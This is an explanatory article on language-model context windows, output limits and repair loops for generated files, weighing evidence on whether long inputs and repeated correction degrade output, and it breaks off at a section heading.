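# Context-window limits and repair loops: how long inputs and repeated correction affect language model output

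## What a context window and a repair loop are

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. People now use these models to write many files that other software has to read, such as source code, configuration files, ledgers, and JSON or XML data. The input is often long because it has to include both the instructions and the material the file draws on. The first version often contains errors. People usually send it back with a list of the errors and ask for a new version, repeating this until the file passes or they give up. Researchers disagree about how much long inputs and repeated correction each lower the quality of the result, and about when correction helps.

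### Tokens, the context window and the output limit

Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates that a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. This holds for prose, but text full of brackets, quotation marks and identifiers usually needs more tokens for the same number of characters.

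The count also depends on the model, because tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) differ between models. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7. Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes the company's estimate that the same input can produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At the top of that range, a file that used to take 30,000 tokens now takes 40,500.

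The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, meaning a single request and its reply. Input and output both count toward it, as do reasoning tokens, the working notes that many recent models write before their answer and that the user may never see. Anthropic's *Context windows* adds that documents, images and the definitions of any tools the model may use also count. A separate, much smaller output limit caps the number of tokens the model may write in one call.

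OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for a model the company released in 2026, gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, the sum of a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. In English prose, that is roughly 690,000 words of input and 96,000 words of output. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November 2026. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists the same three limits for it.

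Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a context window of a million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens per call. Its older models have a 200,000-token window, which Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* describes as about 500 pages. A model's window can also differ between products. Claude Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens through Anthropic's API (the interface for software developers) but 500,000 in the paid chat plans.

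These limits have grown quickly. According to OpenAI, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had a window of 128,000 tokens and an output limit of 16,384. It could read a 30,000-token file but could not write one in a single call. GPT-6 Astra can write as many tokens in one reply as that version of GPT-4o could hold in its entire window.

### What happens at the limit

A job that outgrows the window can end in several ways, depending on the maker and on settings that the developer chose.

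The simplest way for an API to handle an input that exceeds the context window is to refuse it. According to *Create a model response*, a page in OpenAI's API reference, such a request fails with an error by default. Anthropic's API also returns an error, with the message "prompt is too long". Programmers can see that the request failed but may not know what made the input too long. In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer kept getting OpenAI's error even though the instructions were only 7,000 characters and users' messages were short. The programmer suspected search results, or hidden conversation history added by OpenAI's servers.

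A developer can instead let the server drop old text. With OpenAI's truncation setting on "auto", the server removes items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits, so the call goes through. Anthropic's chat interfaces can also work on a "first in, first out" basis. But the original request and the source material are usually at the beginning, so the model may keep correcting a file after the server has dropped its specification. Compaction is a gentler option. As OpenAI describes it, the server replaces the earlier history with a shorter item once the token count crosses a threshold.

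The output can also break off when the reply reaches the output limit or a lower cap that the developer set, or when the input and output together fill the window. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens against the cap, so a model that reasons at length has less room left for the file.

A truncated reply arrives as a successful response, not an error. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that every successful response includes a field giving the reason the model stopped, which may be that it reached a limit. A program that doesn't check this field will treat half a file as a whole one. The guide shows how to ask the model to continue from where it left off and then join the pieces. If a tool call (a structured request from the model to run some other program) is cut off, the guide recommends retrying with a higher limit.

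### Valid files and correct files

An essay that breaks off nine tenths of the way through is still nine tenths of an essay. A structured file, meaning text that must obey a formal grammar or schema, may be worth nothing in the same condition. Here is a tiny ledger in JSON, a common format for data, with two accounts and one entry:

```
{"accounts": [{"id": "A1", "name": "Cash"},
              {"id": "A2", "name": "Rent"}],
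 "entries":  [{"date": "2026-03-01", "debit": "A2",
               "credit": "A1", "amount": 900}]}
```

If the last brace is missing, a standard parser, the program that reads the format, rejects the whole text, including the parts that were fine. If "A2" in the entry is changed to "A3", the parser accepts the file, but the entry now points to an account that does not exist. Programmers call this a dangling reference, and catching it takes a further check. In a long file, the model may have to keep a definition and a reference consistent when they are 20,000 tokens apart.

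An all-or-nothing standard is harder to meet when the file is longer. Suppose a ledger has 1,000 entries and the model has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole ledger is correct is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a model can be very reliable on individual entries and still fail on most files.

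A ledger file that records the rent as 9,000 when the lease sets it at 900 is wrong, even if the file parses, its references resolve, and the debit equals the credit. A file is valid when it passes a validator, which is any program that checks an output, such as a parser, schema checker, compiler, or test suite. It is correct when its content is what the task required. A machine can check validity in a moment, but to check correctness, someone has to compare the file with the source material or the intention behind it, and often nobody has written that intention down in a form that a program could check.

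The gap is narrower, but remains, for code that comes with good tests, since tests check some of what the code does as well as its form. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, used compilation and test runs to measure success on software tasks, and they acknowledge that such checks may miss errors in meaning or problems with general quality.

### The repair loop

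Kiecker and colleagues define a repair loop as any procedure in which a model generates something, a check follows, and the model repairs what failed, until the result passes or the procedure reaches a fixed limit. Written out as an algorithm:

1. Generate. Send the model the instructions and the source material, and receive a first version of the file.
2. Validate. Run the validator on the latest version.
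3. If the version passes, stop and return it.
4. If the number of repairs has reached the limit, stop and report failure.
5. Otherwise return the errors to the model together with the faulty version, ask for a new version, and go back to step 2.

Each trip through step 5 is a repair pass. Step 4 has a limit because the loop might otherwise never end. A new version can contain a regression, which is a fault in something that worked before, and the next pass may fix that fault but bring back the old one. Developers tend to choose the limit by habit. Kiecker and colleagues found that three or five attempts were common and that tool builders seldom gave evidence for the number. Among the tools they discuss, INTERVENOR stops within three turns and PairCoder within ten.

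The errors in step 5 can come from external feedback or from self-critique. External feedback is a report from a validator or a person. For example, a parser may report that the file ended before a bracket closed, a result that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Self-critique is feedback that a model writes on its own output when asked to list what is wrong with the file, without running anything. The model can miss the same fault in review that it made in writing. It can also flag something that was right, and the next pass may well damage it. Kiecker and colleagues sort earlier repair tools partly by this distinction, separating those that rely on a language model alone from those that feed back compiler errors, run-time failures and other execution results.

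External feedback is also limited, because a validator catches only the errors it checks for. The ledger with rent of 9,000 would pass validation and leave the loop at step 3 on the first try. Allowing more passes would not help, because the loop stops once the output is valid and ensures correctness only as far as the validator checks for it.

### How the history grows

A model carries nothing over from one call to the next. OpenAI describes each request as independent and stateless. A conversation continues only because the developer's program, or the company's server on its behalf, sends the earlier messages again. The developer of a repair loop therefore has to decide what the input includes on each pass. The loop can keep every earlier attempt and error report, or it can build a new prompt from the original request, the latest version and the latest errors. Both designs are in use. OpenCodeInterpreter,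 one of the tools that Kiecker and colleagues tested, originally built a new prompt every round, and they converted it to a running conversation for their experiment.

The difference is large when the files are long. For example, a job might have 40,000 tokens of instructions and source material, a 30,000-token output file, and error reports of 1,000 tokens each. The model has a 200,000-token window and writes out the whole file again on every pass.

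| Call | Input, all history kept | Input plus output, all history kept | Input, latest version only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First attempt | 40,000 | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Repair 1 | 71,000 | 101,000 | 71,000 |
| Repair 2 | 102,000 | 132,000 | 71,000 |
| Repair 3 | 133,000 | 163,000 | 71,000 |
| Repair 4 | 164,000 | 194,000 | 71,000 |
| Repair 5 | 195,000 | 225,000 | 71,000 |

If all history is kept, each pass adds one file and one error report to the input, 31,000 tokens in total. The window holds the first attempt and four repairs. The fifth repair fails because its input of 195,000 tokens fits but leaves room for only 5,000 tokens of output, a sixth of the file. On Claude models from version 4.5 onwards, Anthropic's API accepts such a call, and the reply stops when the window is full. On earlier models, the API refuses the call if the developer has asked for more output than the window can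 hold.

In general, if the source material takes S tokens, the file takes F, each error report takes E, and the window holds W, the kth repair fits when S + k(F + E) + F ≤ W. In this example, k ≤ 130,000 / 31,000, or about 4.2, so at most four repairs fit.

Reasoning tokens leave even less room for repairs. Recent Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.5, keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the history by default. Opus 4.5 has a 200,000-token window, so if it generated 10,000 reasoning tokens in each call of the example, only two repairs would fit.

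A larger window delays the problem, but using it costs more. GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens would allow 28 repairs of this file with everything kept. But from the eighth repair on, the input would exceed 272,000 tokens, above which OpenAI doubles its input price and raises its output price by half. The model also has to process the old attempts again on every pass. Over a first attempt and ten repairs, it would process 2,145,000 input tokens with the history kept, compared with 750,000 if only the latest version were sent. Caching lets model makers charge less for text that an earlier call already contained (a tenth of the normal rate for GPT-6 Astra), but cached text still takes up the same space in the window.

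Sending only the latest version keeps every repair call at 71,000 tokens, so the loop could run indefinitely without filling the window. But the model then has no record of earlier repairs. If the second repair removed a fault and the fourth is about to bring it back, nothing in the input shows that the fault was fixed before.

A loop that keeps its history therefore changes two things. By the fourth repair in the example, the input is about four times as long as it was at the start, and the model has also processed the file four more times. If the result is worse than the first attempt, either the longer input or the repeated passes could be the cause. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot. An experimenter can test the effect of length alone with one long input and no repairs. Repetition could do harm even in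 a short input, because each pass could break something that worked. An experimenter can test this by keeping the input length steady across repeated passes.

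## Three views of long inputs and repeated repair

There are three competing explanations for why a long repair loop can leave a model's output no better than before, or worse. The degradation view is that long inputs and repeated passes themselves make the output worse. The engineering view is that the harm comes from the limits of particular models and tools, and that better models and external checks remove it. The resampling view is that a repair pass is mostly another attempt at the same task, so its gains mean little until someone compares them with the gains from fresh attempts. Proponents of these views usually make weaker claims than the versions given here.

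### The degradation view

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) concludes that language model performance becomes "increasingly unreliable as input length grows". Developers often assume instead that a model can use the 10,000th token as well as the 100th. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, on tasks that stayed equally difficult while the input grew. The tasks were easy, and one was simply to copy out a list of repeated words. Chroma reasons that if length hurts performance on tasks like these, it should hurt more in real work, where a model has to combine facts from many places.

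In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) report that models do worse on long inputs even when they can recite the relevant text word for word, and even when the filler is blank space. They therefore reject the view that helping models find the relevant passage is enough to solve the problem. If this holds generally, a developer cannot fix a long repair prompt just by putting the specification where the model will find it, because the old attempts and error reports would still reduce performance by making the input longer.

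The boldest statement comes from Odriozola Schick (2026), in *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering*, who takes degradation as an axiom. Response quality falls as the window fills, at a rate above zero for every architecture. As a first approximation, the fidelity of a response after P tokens of accumulated text is

F(P) = 1 − rP / 100,000

where r is the share of fidelity lost per 100,000 tokens, which the author puts at 1–2%. The size of the window does not appear in the formula. A larger window therefore lets a developer put in more text but does not keep quality up for any longer. With r at 2%, a developer who wants fidelity of at least 97.5% has to compress the history before it reaches 125,000 tokens, whether the window holds 200,000 or a million. The paper advises acting at half that point, since the compression itself happens inside the window. It also argues that losses compound.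 The output of one cycle becomes the input of the next, so a summary written late, from a degraded window, passes its faults on to everything that follows.

The formula predicts only a small decline, though. In the repair loop of the earlier example, the input grew from 40,000 tokens to 164,000 by the fourth repair. At a loss of 2% per 100,000 tokens, fidelity falls from 0.992 to 0.967. Odriozola Schick expects a plateau and then a steep collapse as inputs grow longer, but concedes that the shape of the curve is "not yet measured". Odriozola Schick, who works independently, based the 2% rate on work over some 60 sessions with Opus-class models, Anthropic's larger ones, and other researchers have yet to confirm it. Even if the deductions are sound, they are no better supported than the axiom they depend on.

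The case against repetition rests on a better-tested mechanism. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them, turn after turn, to look up words and keep a running total. The researchers then planted a chosen share of errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the number of turns was the same. They call this self-conditioning, and hypothesize that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-ridden record with more errors. Larger models were no less prone to it. A repair loop that keeps its history gives the model such a record, because every earlier attempt in it failed.

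Neither Chroma nor Du and colleagues say that the harm from long inputs is inherent. Chroma does not explain the mechanism. It concludes that how information is presented in the input matters more than whether it is there at all, which is both advice to engineers and a warning about length. Du and colleagues found the closed models they tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0) more robust than two small open ones. They connect the losses to a bias about position that models acquire in training, which better training might presumably reduce. They also show that shortening the input helps, and they caution that they tested only five models on four tasks.

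### Attention dilution

The mathematical argument that length must do harm starts from attention, the mechanism by which most language models draw on earlier text. For each token it is about to write, the model computes a score for every token already in the input. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to one. The model draws on each token in proportion to its weight. A model has many attention heads, each of which does this separately with its own scores.

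Suppose the model is writing the rent into a ledger, and a single token in a long input gives the amount. Let that token score D points above each of the other N − 1 tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is then

w = e^D / (e^D + N − 1)

| Tokens in the input, N | Weight on the relevant token if D = 10 | D needed to keep the weight at 0.69 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 12.3 |
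| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 14.6 |

In the middle column, the relevant token keeps the same lead over every competitor, but the number of competitors grows a hundredfold by the last row. Its weight stays steady only if the lead grows with ln N, the natural logarithm of the input length, which is about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same requirement for the more realistic case in which the scores of irrelevant tokens vary at random.

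A trained model cannot supply that growing lead indefinitely, according to Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. They prove that if all scores lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, the weight on every token must shrink towards zero as the input grows. They also prove that such limits exist in any model of the standard design with a finite vocabulary, so training cannot remove the problem at every length.

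The proof does not establish the length at which the trouble starts, which depends on how far apart the scores are. Veličković and colleagues measured this gap in two of Google's open Gemma models as they processed about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap between the highest and lowest score in a head averaged just under 6, but in one head it reached 33. By the toy formula, a gap of 6 allows one token a weight of at most 0.09 at that length, and 0.0004 at a million tokens. A gap of 33 would allow it practically all the weight even at a million. So an average head in those models already spread its attention over a short file, while the sharpest could in principle pick out one token from the largest windows now available. But sharp attention requires large internal parameters, which the researchers say promote overfitting.

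*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes two main ways for designers to counter dilution without relying on training alone. They can sharpen the scores as the input grows or limit which tokens receive any weight.

Sharpening usually means multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with ln N. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, show in a simplified mathematical model that this is the right order of growth. If the factor grows more slowly, the tokens' internal representations all collapse in one direction, and if it grows faster, the tokens stop exchanging information. This result supports the scaling used in Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that logarithmic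 growth is only one case, because the factor needed depends on how many competitors score close to the top.

Repair histories seem difficult for that account. Each old version of a file contains a near-copy of the line that matters. If the input contains five versions and their copies of the line all score equally, none of them can get more than a fifth of the weight, however much higher they score than the rest of the input. A scaling factor can't separate the copies, because it only widens gaps that already exist between scores.

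The other approach, sparse attention, gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that a fixed number k of relevant tokens can then keep weights of about 1/k each at any input length, provided their scores exceed those of the other tokens by more than a fixed threshold.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution directly and then tried both remedies. They trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to pick the right document out of a collection placed in its input. As the collection grew to about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. On one set of web search questions, the model ranked the right document first only 0.2% of the time. Sharpening and sparse attention together raised this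 to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% achieved by a conventional search model built on the same base. Most of the collapse was therefore a design fault that the researchers could correct, though both models still missed about four questions in five.

Dilution also doesn't fully explain the reported losses. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a diluted weight does not necessarily change what a layer passes on. A later step rescales the layer's output, which can restore a faint signal as long as the number of tokens with competing content stays bounded. In one test by Du and colleagues, two open models lost accuracy even though they gave the filler no attention, so something other than dilution caused the loss, perhaps the distance between the evidence and the question.

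### The engineering view

If two changes to the arithmetic of attention can recover most of a collapse, other losses may be just as temporary. People who take this view can cite how fast models have improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding one of eight similar items in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, against 73.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Padding also does less damage than it used to. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), lengthening a prompt from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's score on a set of puzzles by only 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the same paper reports a far larger collapse when a model repeatedly rewrote its own stored lessons. The padding test was meant to rule out length as the cause.

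A second argument reverses the calculation for the 1,000-entry ledger. Sinha and colleagues ask how many steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no mistake falls to s. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently, the answer is ln(s) / ln(p). For an even chance of success, a model that is right 99% of the time can complete about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can complete about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. An apparent limit on task length may only reflect the model's current error rate.

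They also found that thinking models, which write out reasoning before they answer, did not become less accurate when their history contained errors. Self-conditioning, the best explanation for how repetition could cause harm, was therefore absent in one class of models as early as September 2025, at least on running totals.

OpenAI's account of Astra covers how a model keeps the history of its repairs. Compaction saves room in the window, but OpenAI admits that each round can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and it can search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. A model on its fourth repair could look up what the second one changed without having every old version in its input. OpenAI called the feature experimental when it launched Astra,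 and its announcement includes no measurement of how much detail the notes preserve.

External checks are the other half of the engineering case, and probably the stronger half. A parser applies the same rules to the tenth version of a file as to the first, however long the history has grown. A program can therefore save any version that passes and reject later ones that fail, so further passes can't make the result worse as measured by the parser. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, an undated post, relies on this kind of argument. It clarifies what an earlier study by the same researchers, in which models damaged documents over many rounds of editing, did not claim. The post says that production systems "can mitigate these effects through verification loops, orchestration, and domain-specific tooling". Orchestration here means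 software that decides which model call comes next and what goes into it.

"Mitigate" is weaker than "remove", and the post gives no figures for how much such systems help. The researchers' own simple set-up, which let models run code and work with files, did not eliminate the damage. Microsoft expects better models and tools to reduce these failures further, but describes reliable long delegation as an open problem for research and engineering. Both companies sell such systems, so they have a reason to present the harm as curable. They may still be right, but measurements from outside the companies should count for more.

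### The resampling view

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. Retrying will therefore succeed more often than a single attempt, even if nobody tells the model what went wrong. If a repair loop raises the pass rate from 60% to 75%, the gain shows that trying again helps, but the error reports may have contributed nothing to it.

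In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with using the same budget to draw more programs from the original prompt and run the tests on each. With Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they found that the gains from repair over this alternative were often modest and sometimes absent. Their explanation is that models tend to succeed at repair on the same tasks where they succeed at writing the program. On an easy task, the model is likely to fix its mistake, but it is also likely to get the task right if it starts again.

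Verma (2026) argues in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* that a loop that uses k extra samples deserves credit only for what it achieves beyond k uninformed ones. In Verma's results for a 1.5-billion-parameter code model from 2024, repair with real test feedback solved 12.2 percentage points more tasks than a single attempt, but 6.1 points fewer than the same number of blind retries, which did not show the model its failed program.

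Verma attributes this shortfall to anchoring. A model with its failed program in the context tends to make small edits to it, and often returns nearly the same program, while a fresh attempt can take a different approach. This explanation goes further than the claim that repair is just another attempt, because it implies that a repair pass is worse than a fresh attempt. It also gives the degradation view some support, since the harm comes from keeping the history. But Verma found no harm from adding solved examples of other tasks to the prompt, so extra text alone did not cause the shortfall.

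Even in these two papers, repair did better under some conditions. Olausson and colleagues saw larger gains on harder problems and when they used more of the budget for a varied set of first programs. Repair also improved when a stronger model or a human programmer explained the fault. In Verma's data, the harm from anchoring shrank as first attempts got better, and repair and blind retries were statistically tied at 7 billion parameters. In contrast, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that repair matched or beat fresh attempts on three of four models and used fewer tokens on all four. However, only the fresh attempts were run with randomness, so the comparison is not clean.

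These three papers all tested programming exercises, many no longer than a single function, so the resampling view may apply less well to long files. A fresh attempt at the 1,000-entry ledger has the same 37% chance of being entirely correct, however close the last attempt came. If the last version had one wrong entry, a repair that changes only that entry keeps the other 999. Anchoring helps in this case because the developer wants the model to leave nearly everything unchanged.

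### The fix-and-break model

Most of these claims are claims about two rates, and a little arithmetic shows how they interact. Imagine that a developer runs the same loop on many files. Let q be the share of files that are correct at a given point, f the chance that a pass fixes a wrong file, and b the chance that a pass breaks a right one. The correct files after the next pass are the right ones that survived it and the wrong ones that it fixed:

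next q = (1 − b)q + f(1 − q)

With q = 0.8, f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. A pass is three times as likely to fix a wrong file as to break a right one, yet the share of right files falls because there are four times as many right files as wrong ones. If the passes continue, q tends towards f / (f + b), or 0.75, where fixes and breaks balance. The starting share doesn't affect this final level, so a batch that began at 0.5 would climb to 0.75 under the same passes.

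In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues published the same formula in different notation and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They estimated the two rates from one round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the observed curves. The models had no external feedback. Each round's input contained only the latest answer, which is one reason to treat the rates as constant. In a loop that keeps its whole history, the input changes with every pass, and f and b may change with it.

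Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that a single pass improves the total only if f is greater than bq / (1 − q). At q = 0.75, the fix rate has to be more than three times the break rate. At q = 0.95, it has to be more than 19 times the break rate, so if a pass breaks more than about 5% of right files, no fix rate can make up for it. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this condition matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Better models won't necessarily make repetition harmless. As first attempts improve, an unchecked pass has more right files to break and fewer wrong ones to fix, so b has to fall quickly to compensate.

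If a perfect check stops the loop as soon as a file is correct, no correct file goes back to the model, so b is effectively zero. After t passes, the share of correct files is 1 − (1 − f)^t (1 − q), which is 0.93 for three passes in the example.

The table compares that case with others that also start from q = 0.8. Where f halves on each pass, it starts at 0.3. The leaky check accepts half of the wrong files. The last two rows use fresh attempts instead of repair, with a perfect check.

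| Case | After 1 pass | After 3 passes | In the long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No check, f = 0.3, b = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| No check, f halves each pass, b = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Perfect check, f = 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Perfect check, f halves each pass | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Leaky check, f = 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Fresh attempts, all files equally hard | 0.96 | 0.998 | 1 |
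| Fresh attempts, only hard files fail | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1 |

On the degradation view, b is well above zero and f decays as the history grows. The second row shows what happens when nothing stops the loop. The fourth row shows that a decaying f still matters even with a perfect check. No file gets worse, but about a tenth never become correct, however many passes the developer allows.

The engineering view is that checks bring b to zero. This holds for correctness as well as validity only if the check can identify a correct file. The leaky check also never sends a correct file back, but it lets wrong files leave the loop early, so the share of correct files levels off at 0.85. With this check, tripling the number of passes gains about one file in a hundred, far less than a better check would gain.

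The resampling view is that f is no better than the success rate of a fresh attempt on the same files. That rate depends on why the files failed. If all files are equally hard, a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time, so it is much better than a repair pass that succeeds 30% of the time. But if three quarters of the files are easy and always succeed, while the rest are hard and succeed 20% of the time, the first attempt still gets 80% of the files right, but every failure is a hard file. A fresh attempt at one of those has only a 20% chance of success, so repair at 30% is better. This may partly explain why Olausson and colleagues saw repair do better on harder problems.

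To measure f and b, an experimenter has to record which items changed. Reitich shows why totals are not enough, using a 2024 result from Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 arithmetic problems right, reviewed its own answers, and ended with 183 right. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, and the fix rate could have been anything from zero to 100%. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports fixes and breaks separately, as recovery and regression, and the net change is the difference between them.

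The rate at which a model breaks working programs also depends on its input. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that had passed their tests, and the revision broke 28. When the input also included material that another model had written to help, the revision broke 100. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different break rates and both be right if they gave it different inputs.

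### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to questions that experiments can answer, at least for particular models and tasks.

- Does a longer input lower accuracy when the task stays the same, and at what length does the loss begin in models from 2026? If accuracy holds up to the limit of the window, the degradation view has to rest on repetition alone.
- How often does a repair pass break something that was right? The answer may differ between self-critique and external feedback, and between a loop that keeps its history and one that sends only the latest version.
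- How much of correctness can a check cover? Tests may cover most of what a short function should do but say little about whether the code is secure or easy to maintain, and for many documents no automatic check exists.
- Does a repair pass fix more of the failed files than a fresh attempt would at the same cost, and does the answer change when the file is 30,000 tokens long?

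## Whether long inputs alone lower quality, and at what length

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models missed facts more often when the facts were in the middle of a long input than when they were at the beginning or end. Many researchers then assumed that a model could handle long inputs once it could find the right passage.

A long input usually has more facts to combine and more passages that resemble the relevant one than a short input does, and it often comes with a harder question. To measure the effect of length alone, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and add text that contributes nothing to it.

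### The same question with more filler

A common test of long inputs, the needle test, hides one or more facts ("needles") in a long text and asks the model to return them. In the standard version, the question and the needle share most of their words, so a model can succeed by matching them, and most models score almost perfectly. In a July 2025 study of 18 models, Chroma varied how closely the needle matched the question. The researchers wrote eight needles for each question, ranging from near-restatements to loosely related sentences, and hid them in essays or academic papers at eight input lengths and 11 positions.

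With little filler, the stronger models found even the loosely worded needles. As the filler grew, accuracy fell faster on those needles than on the close matches. The question and the needle had not changed, so the extra text must have caused the loss. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test, unlike in the 2023 study.

The kind of filler also mattered. One needle was a college classmate's advice to write every week, and Chroma added decoys such as a professor's advice to write every day. One decoy lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the damage grew with input length. All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences than when it left the essays intact, a result the company could not explain. Token count alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a long input will do. The old versions in a repair history are probably a bad kind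 of filler, because they cover the same material as the current file and are partly wrong.

In a test closer to ordinary use, Chroma also gave the models 306 questions about long chat histories, once with the whole history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did much better with the short version. Reasoning before answering improved both scores but did not eliminate the difference. The difference was widest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer when unsure. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that certain dates were missing from a history that contained them.

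These tests all ask for a short reply, whereas Chroma's word-copying test asks for a reply as long as the input. Chroma gave each model a list of 25 to 10,000 words, all the same except one (for example, "apple" repeated with a single "apples"), and asked for an exact copy. It scored each copy by the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into the original. Every model got worse as the list grew. Some repeated the common word until they hit the output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro began to write words that were not in the list. Models were more likely to put the unique word in the right place if it came early in the list.

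This result is worrying because a repair pass that outputs a whole file again consists mostly of copying. But a ledger is easier to copy in one respect, because its entries differ and a model is less likely to lose its place. Chroma also switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum. And because input and output grew together, we can't tell from the test which of them caused the harm.

### Perfect retrieval and blank filler

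In October 2025, Du and colleagues tried to rule out search failures. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put filler between them. The four tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, solving school mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and writing short functions. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

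Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word from inputs padded with filler to 30,000 tokens, as many as it did without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On the adding task, about 7,000 tokens of essays cut its score by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while its recitation score fell by only 8%.

The table shows the losses in the test mentioned earlier, in which the researchers masked the filler so that the two open models could not attend to it. The masked tokens still took up positions, so the evidence stayed as far from the question as before.

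| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Writing functions | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Accuracy also fell when the researchers put the evidence directly before the question and blank space in front of both, so the distance between evidence and question can't fully explain the decline. With 30,000 blank tokens, the losses reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The models could attend to the blanks in this test, so attention dilution may have contributed.

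The larger commercial models of the time mostly lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o made no errors on the adding task and lost 7.0 points in mathematics, 3.1 in coding and 1.0 on the exam questions. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 6.0 points in mathematics but 67.6 on the exam questions, which left it with 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions, and its score is weak evidence about its reasoning. Du and colleagues skipped the recitation test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long passages, so they established perfect retrieval only for the two small models.

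Their remedy takes two calls. In the first, the model recites the parts of the long input that are relevant to the question. The second contains only the recited text and the question, so the model solves a short problem. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no filler. GPT-4o gained less on one set of questions from RULER, a standard long-input benchmark, where its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000.

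A repair loop could do something similar with two calls. The first would quote the parts of the specification that the error report concerns, and the second would fix the file using only those parts of the specification. The second call can't recover anything the first one missed. The method also helps little when the task depends on most of the input, such as converting a long ledger from one format to another.

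### Whether the drop comes near the limit

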